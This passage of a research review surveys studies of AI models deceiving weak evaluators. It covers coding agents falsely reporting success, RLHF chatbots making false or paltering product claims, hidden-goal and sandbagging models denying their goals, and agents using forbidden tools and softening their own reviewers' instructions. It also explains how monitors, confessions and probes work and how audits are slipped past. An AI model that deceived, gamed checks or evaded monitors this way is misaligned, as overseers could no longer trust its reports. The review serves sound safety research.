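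Xu and colleagues plotted each model's deception rate against its ability, measured by its score on a similar public benchmark. On tool-use tasks, more capable models generally deceived less when given an inducement. On coding tasks they deceived slightly more, and on long workflows most models' deception rates were too close to 100% for ability to make a visible difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models that took more turns to finish did not consistently deceive more. So neither a lack of ability nor the length of a task explains the false reports in general.

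Impossible tasks, such as those in Anthropic's card, avoid part of the problem. Every model fails all of them, so a difference in how often models claim success can only come from how they treat failure. A benchmark could include both easy-to-check and hard-to-check impossible tasks, but it would have to ensure that models recognise both kinds as impossible equally often.

### Mistakes that look like deception

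A model may also report success by mistake. Sediqin and colleagues state that their method shows that a report is false, but cannot show that the agent knew it was. An agent that gets a calculation wrong without noticing will report that it has finished, and it cannot see the hidden answer that would reveal the error.

The other two agent benchmarks deal with this better. Xu and colleagues give the agent the relevant facts, for example by having a tool report that a file doesn't exist, and then check whether the agent claims to have downloaded it. Zhang and colleagues use only what the agent had already observed. A model may still overlook something in a long record, but that seems unlikely to explain why it would write a fake label and give it the name of the real one.

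The models admitted the truth at once when Greenblatt asked, which he takes as a sign that they may have known, at some level, that the work was incomplete. But a question such as "did you complete the full instructions?" may prompt the model to compare its work with the instructions for the first time. Greenblatt leaves open whether the knowledge was readily available to the model when it wrote its report.

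Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model's work look worse than it is. Greenblatt almost never saw the models express doubt about the quality of their work, and when they did admit failure they usually blamed something outside their control, which points to a bias. But neither K-Bench nor the re-grading study counted reports that were too modest. K-Bench's list of 16 faults includes overclaiming but not underclaiming. Counting both on the same runs would take little work and would be better evidence on whether the reports are biased than another count of false successes.

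Some researchers would put more weight on limited ability. Greenblatt says he often couldn't tell whether it was the cause. When a hard task came with complicated constraints, for instance, the models often relaxed the constraints until the result was worthless. He thinks this happened partly because they didn't understand the task and partly because they didn't check whether the easier version was acceptable. He also thinks poor judgment about software explains some of the models' reluctance to test programs end to end.

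People have told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than the Claude models do, although it is less competent on tasks without a clear specification. If limited ability were the main cause of overselling, one would expect the opposite. This is hearsay about two products, but the comparison of GPT-5.6 Luna with Claude Opus 5 suggests the same. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, which made them better at such work but also taught them to exploit the grading.

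### What observers miss

Reports of deception cover only the cases that someone discovered. Greenblatt learned about the failed script because he needed the machines. If he had never used them, he would have counted the job as a success. The true rate of deception on poorly checked work may therefore be higher than it appears. On well-checked work, a failed test often makes the agent fix the fault before it reports anything, so the user never sees a false claim.

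Memory and attention also add bias. A person who spends a day on work that turns out to be hollow will remember it and look harder at the next job of the same kind, which could exaggerate the contrast between checkable and uncheckable work.

Automatic audits have blind spots too, and Sediqin and colleagues measured one in their own system. One check in the system traces where each value came from to find correct answers that the agent never computed. They planted the correct answer in runs that had passed this check. When the planted value had no apparent source, the audit caught 36 of 38. When a piece of executed code wrote the value to the file, it caught 2 of 45, because the value looked like the result of a computation. Training a model against this audit would reward it for using the second method.

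### Whether people can still check the work

Greenblatt doesn't think today's models are well aligned in the sense of really trying to do what they should, though he writes that many people think so, especially employees of AI companies. But he thinks a second copy of a model usually gives a fairly accurate picture of the work if it is told to review the work critically and distrust its description.

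When the model doing the work launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that produced gentler reviews. Some write-ups led reviewers to mistake a cheat for an achievement, in a few cases even when the instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt estimates that, on the tasks where the problem was worst, prompts and reviews tailored to it solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another. He had to design these measures himself and expects a general-purpose version to do worse.

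Brueckner and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that the large differences between models show that honesty can be trained, and that checking an agent's claims against its actions takes few resources. Sediqin and colleagues likewise rejected many passing scores on two benchmarks without needing a model's judgment: 77% of those they rejected on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench. But many of those rejections were for unstable scores rather than dishonesty. More importantly, their method needs a grader that a program can rerun, so it works on tasks that were already checkable. Greenblatt's worst cases have no such grader.

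For the next few years, he forecasts a situation he calls Slopolis, in which even very capable models produce poor but good-looking work wherever checking is hard. He expects people to be able to notice this when it happens. He is less sure they will be able to fix it, and he thinks AI companies are biased against noticing.

### Changing only what the evaluator sees

None of these observations can distinguish deception that exploits a blind spot from the other explanations, because well-checked and poorly checked tasks also differ in many other ways. To tell them apart, researchers would need to keep the task and its difficulty the same and change only what the evaluator can see.

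The closest evidence so far comes from the weak-checking condition of Xu and colleagues. On tool-use tasks, it increased deception in all nine models, although the facts and tools were the same as in the neutral version. This is evidence that models respond to information about checking. But incentives increased deception even more in eight of the nine, so any kind of temptation may have this effect. A remark that the system trusts the agent's word may also suggest that nobody minds a false entry. The neutral version includes no special information about checking, and a version stating that the checking will be thorough is missing.

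Models may also detect that they are in an experiment. When Xu and colleagues added inducements one at a time for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many responses included safety warnings. The scenarios with more inducements apparently looked to the model like attempts to manipulate it.

A cleaner design would start from ordinary jobs that agents have failed. The experimenter would save each run after the agent stops working but before it writes its report, then continue the run from two identical copies. One copy would be told, truthfully, that the evaluator will read the full log, and the other that the evaluator will see only the report. Because the copies share every action, error and observation up to that point, neither the difficulty of the job nor a mistake in the work could explain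 a difference in the reports.

If the model claims success in 45% of its reports when the log is hidden and 30% when it is visible, the 15-point difference would be due to what the evaluator can see. The remaining 30% could still be honest error, habit or something else. The message about the log might also prompt the model to reread its work, so both copies should receive the same instruction to reread it.

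If the difference were close to zero and the models believed the messages, limited ability would become a better explanation. Separate habits for different kinds of task would also remain possible, because a model with such habits would report in the same way on both copies. Comparing the copies would reveal a model that adjusts to what it is told about its evaluator, as late versions of o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. To detect separate habits, researchers would still need to control the checking during training.

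## Experiments that improve the checking

If evaluators' blind spots cause deception, narrowing them during training should reduce it. The repaired reading experiment tested this by giving the reward model the full story, but it also changed what the model being trained could read. Cleaner tests change only what the evaluator learns.

### Letting raters see the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot can see the table of their features, so the customer has to ask. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so a false promise of 8K can get a good rating because the customer hasn't yet found out that it is false.

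RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The customer first decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the outcome. The customer rates the conversation only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The two kinds of rating measure different things:

- foresight value: the average benefit of the customer's decision, given what the customer believes about the products
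- hindsight value: the average benefit of the same decision, given what the simulation assumes about the products

The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does, because the simulation does not rely on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, since its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said.

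The researchers trained two small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger Llama model playing the customer and simulating outcomes. They scored true utility as −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did, while the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none of the televisions had it.

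Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who collected only the first set of ratings would slightly prefer the misleading chatbot, even though it scored more than a point lower than the other in the later set. Both chatbots had the same tasks, starting model and training algorithm, so the difference must come from what the rater knew. This is good evidence that deception can get higher ratings when raters have a blind spot, and that closing the blind spot can remove this advantage.

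However, a language model gave all the ratings used in training, and people only tested the finished chatbots. In the human study, customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not have discovered that a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable television. The raters also judged work that they could not check at first but could check later. The method helps much less when the consequences take years to appear, or when the simulation is no more accurate than the rater.

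Honesty learned in the shop also carried over a little to other subjects. On a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better, one of the models scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

### What immediate ratings do to truthfulness

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined how the chatbots trained on immediate ratings had changed. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to truth. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios: one in which the chatbot's table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, one in which it showed that the product lacked the feature, and one in which it left this unspecified. The table below shows how often the Llama-3-8B chatbot claimed that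 the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that deception increased most where the chatbot didn't know the truth, which is right in percentage points. But in relative terms, claims that contradicted the table grew more, nearly sixfold compared with fourfold for deceptive claims where the chatbot didn't know the truth.

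They also measured how far the model's claims depended on its beliefs. They estimated its belief from the probability it gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question, then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserted the statement to the customer. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs, and also if it systematically says the opposite of what it believes. It is near 1 if the claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers found that the model had not become confused about the products but had become less committed to reporting what it knew. A multiple-choice question is a rough way to measure belief, but this is still better evidence than the reading experiment offers, where the model was probably guessing.

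Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement, so an evaluator who checked each sentence for accuracy would miss them. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. After adjusting for other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a loss in the customer's true utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The loss after training was larger than the loss associated with claims made without evidence.

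The effect also spread beyond shopping, but more weakly. Four kinds of misleading language increased by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios and by about 8% to 10% in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. These figures depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as misleading, which human raters often disagreed about with one another.

### Critiques, debate and solutions that are easy to check

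Another approach is to help the evaluator. A second model can write a critique pointing out possible faults, or two models can debate, arguing for different answers while a judge decides between them. Both methods assume that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Bootstrapping, which put an intermediate teacher between a weak model and a strong one, also strengthened the evaluator and reduced the damage.

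*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early debate experiments, which had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate did not make human judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debaters trained only to persuade, without being given the right answers, could help non-experts, both people and models.

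That last result seems to conflict with the Old Bailey experiment, in which a model trained only to persuade learned to invent evidence, but there the prosecutor had no opponent and the juror could not check the file. Most of the debate studies used questions about stories, and the debaters supported their answers mainly with quotations that had been verified against the text. Having an opponent and verified quotations may have made invention less useful. Both help a judge who lacks information, but they are less likely to help one who has a complete proof and cannot follow it because it is too difficult.

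Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked on the second problem by training a model to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. They used grade-school math problems with known answers. A small verifier model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover model earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover model earned reward for wrong solutions that did. In each round, the verifier learned from both provers' solutions, and the provers then trained against the improved verifier.

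When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training against the verifier kept the solutions easier to judge. During this training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The drop in accuracy on the sneaky prover's work supports what Wen and colleagues saw, since a prover trained to fool a small model also fooled people. This transfer from model to people can help or harm an evaluator, depending on what the reward encourages.

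The solutions that were easier to check were also less often correct, a drop in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points in that experiment, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. They attribute the tax to asking one model to find the answer and explain it at the same time. They instead train a solver only for correct answers, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions to be easy to check without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A model trained with a method similar to the older one got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee suggest that this was partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

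The solver was still wrong on 43% of problems, and the translator had to support those answers too. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that on such problems the faithful translator is trying to trick the verifier, just as the sneaky one is. The method is therefore only as safe as the verifier. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The human checkers in the 2024 experiment judged work that was hard for them to check in the time they had, and the researchers could count their mistakes because the correct answers were known. But training the verifier also required those answers. Kirchner and colleagues describe training with known answers as the easier case and leave training with few or none to future work.

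### Rewarding a separate confession

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed having a model write a second output after finishing a task, a "confession" of any faults, which is rewarded only for honesty. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, quotes an essay in which Boaz Barak and three colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line. A model that misbehaved can earn a reward for reporting itself and still keep any reward it got from the misbehaviour.

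In the earlier coding-agent example, a false claim of success earned a reward of 1 if nobody caught it, while an honest report of failure earned 0.2. With a separate confession, the agent can keep the 1 and earn more by admitting that the tests failed. This removes the penalty for honesty in the confession but still rewards the original false claim. The first report might therefore mislead people as much as before, and they would need to read the confession to learn the truth.

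A judge also has to decide whether the confession is honest. Barak and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to exploit this reward than the ordinary one. This is plausible because a judge can follow up the evidence in an admission, while confirming that nothing went wrong means checking all the work. An admission resembles the counterexample in the bluffing experiments, and a denial resembles the unprovable answer CORRECT, so admitting a fault should be the better strategy if a confirmed admission earns more than a plausible denial. That advantage disappears if the judge cannot confirm the fault even when the model points to it.

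*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that training a model to confess might make it worse at its main task, because both use the same weights. The paper's method instead puts an honest persona in a small set of extra weights that stays switched off during normal work. This protects the model's performance, but it also means the method cannot make the model's ordinary reports more honest. The paper also describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models then admitted to hidden goals as well, which suggests that honesty learned on checkable questions can extend to questions where the text alone would not reveal a lie.

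A model's reports about itself can become unreliable when developers train on them. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two penalties for cheating on coding tasks, one based on a trained detector and the other on the model's own report. After long training, the models cheated about 1% of the time under either penalty. But honest solutions received an average cheating score of 0.37 from the self-report and 0.01 from the detector, so the self-report penalty fell heavily on honest work.

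### Rewarding a safe fallback

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward for the task itself. Success earns 1, a safe fallback earns c and an error earns 0. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", undoing a change or handing the task to another model. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than falling back whenever its chance of success is greater than c.

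Ordinary reinforcement learning can overshoot and teach the model never to try. In a maze where reaching a safe square earned 0.4, two standard algorithms led the model to choose the safe square every time. The cause is that training learns little about an outcome the model has almost stopped producing. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

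The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the pressure to solve the task persists. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time, and fails 1% of the time. If the model can adjust these probabilities directly, the ordinary reward gives success a push of about 0.006, while the new objective gives it about 0.59. Bottman and Oblomkov dealt with a related collapse by starting with a generous reward for honest answers and then reducing it, though they say their threshold is untested on open-ended tasks.

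Arora and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a sentence in the prompt that set how cautious it should be. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. If the model always answered at the boldest setting, it solved about 21% of the problems there and about 18% at the most cautious setting. On that assumption, the most cautious setting led it to decline nearly three quarters of the problems, and about a third of the answers it did give were wrong, down from 79%.

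In Minesweeper, a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing the board reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised successes from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safely kept the model in positions that were easier to win from.

All these rewards came from automatic checks that detected errors. A weaker checker could reverse the incentive. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success, an accepted answer earns 1, and falling back earns 0.4. With a perfect checker, the attempt earns 0.1 on average, so falling back is better. If the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, the attempt earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, so guessing is again better than falling back.

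The mathematics model also became better at declining unanswerable questions in subjects it had not trained on, such as history and medicine. Its score for this rose from 0.472 at a fairly bold setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one. A standard model of similar size scored 0.590. Some of the gain may come from the model following the instruction to be careful. The researchers did not test coding agents, whose overclaiming prompted much of the concern about unfinished work.

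### Training a monitor against the agent

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that confessions work only if a model recognises and discloses its own faults. They trained a second model, the monitor, to find the faults instead. The agent earns its usual reward from a rater that sees only the outcome. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception, quoting the evidence, or reports that it found no deception. A third model, the verifier, checks whether the quotations are real and support the accusation. A confirmed accusation rewards the monitor and penalises the agent, while a false one penalises the monitor.

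Li and colleagues build on the earlier theory, in which deception is advantageous when a policy's apparent value exceeds its true value. They prove that honest behaviour is the stable result if the expected penalty for deception exceeds the advantage gained from it, and if the verifier's average score for any accusation is off by less than half the reward for a correct one.

They tested this on three tasks. In role-play, the agent had a hidden bad motive or had made a mistake no one else knew about, and a user asked about it. In question answering, the agent had access to a forbidden tool that supplied correct answers. In online shopping, it had access to two restricted tools. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on the first two tasks. Training with a monitor started from a model that had already learned to deceive.

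| Training | Deceptive answers in role-play | Use of the forbidden tool | Correct answers without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| Monitor trained alongside | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Weaker monitor trained alongside | 5.6% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The second row shows how strongly the outcome rater's blind spot encouraged use of the forbidden tool. The paper states that training for task success raised deception to nearly 100% in every task, but this model became less deceptive in role-play. The role-play figures also have wide margins of error.

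The fixed monitor in the table could read the same record as the trained one, so access to the record was not enough. With another kind of fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the agent happened to use wording that the monitor missed, and training then reinforced it. Some agents invented respectable reasons for what they had done, and others admitted a mistake but presented a bad motive as innocent. This fits Mallen's argument that training against misbehaviour can select for better concealment, at least when the check stays the same.

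The verifier also has to be good. When Li and colleagues removed the simple check that quotations appeared in the record, the verifier approved about half of the monitor's invalid claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. The result with the weaker monitor is encouraging for people who hope to supervise models more capable than themselves, but the verifier in that test was still Qwen3-8B, the same model as the agent.

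The outcome rater could not check this work, but the monitor could, because the evidence was in the record. The experiment shows that training can remove a blind spot caused by not reading the record. It doesn't test cases where someone reads everything and still misses the problem, such as a legal argument whose flaw only a specialist would notice.

### Reading what the text cannot reveal

Two models may deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is lying, so evaluators can't tell which one by reading the denials. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested in *Telling FIBS* whether probes could distinguish such denials using the models' internal activity.

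The researchers looked only for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations and agent records, half of which contained a falsehood. The falsehoods generally contradicted something established earlier in the text, such as the result of a tool call, so they could label them without knowing anything about the model. At test time, they typically added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

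The first test used agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On a scale where 50% is chance, the best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was larger at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. At that threshold, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model.

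The probes also worked where the text alone could not show whether an answer was true. Models developed in China sometimes give true answers to politically sensitive questions and sometimes false ones. Probes separated clear examples of each with a score of at least 98% for every model except the smallest. This test is more natural because the experimenters did not plant the falsehoods. But the models probably learned them from training that favoured the official position, not because an evaluator failed to notice that they were false.

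Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight versions of a Qwen model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five versions, 81% and 83% on two more, and 63% on the last. These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, who had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting. However, a simpler method did about as well. It involved asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Its median score was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for one of the best probes.

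### Planted and learned deception

The model with the 63% score had been trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it did not believe it had this goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. The score rose to 93% when they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, and a separate method of reading the model's activity also supported their explanation. They may be right, but if researchers can explain any failure by saying that the model lacked the belief, it becomes hard to show that a probe has missed a lie.

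Another of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. It denied having this goal to both groups. At a similar rate of false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-user persona does not believe it has the goal. For an auditor, this is much like a context partition, because a test in the free-user context would find almost nothing.

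Deception learned from a weak evaluator may differ from these cases more than they differ from one another. A model with a planted goal has a specific fact to deny, but a model trained against a blind spot may not have one. The shopping chatbot, for example, may have had no belief that contradicted its promise of a feature that its table left unspecified. Paltering misleads with true statements, which Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude from their target. The models trained as prosecutors on Old Bailey trials became worse at recognising their own inventions.

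In other cases the knowledge does survive. The logic-puzzle probe could still separate derivable puzzles from underivable ones after the models had stopped reporting the difference. The new probes had far more training data than the one that failed in the human-rater experiment, but none of the tests above used a model that had learned to mislead a weak evaluator.

The shopping chatbots would make a good next test for a probe that detects knowing falsehoods, because their tables show what they had been told. The probe should flag promises of a feature that is listed as missing. If it flagged these but not promises about unspecified features, developers would know that it catches lies but misses claims the model makes without knowing whether they are true.
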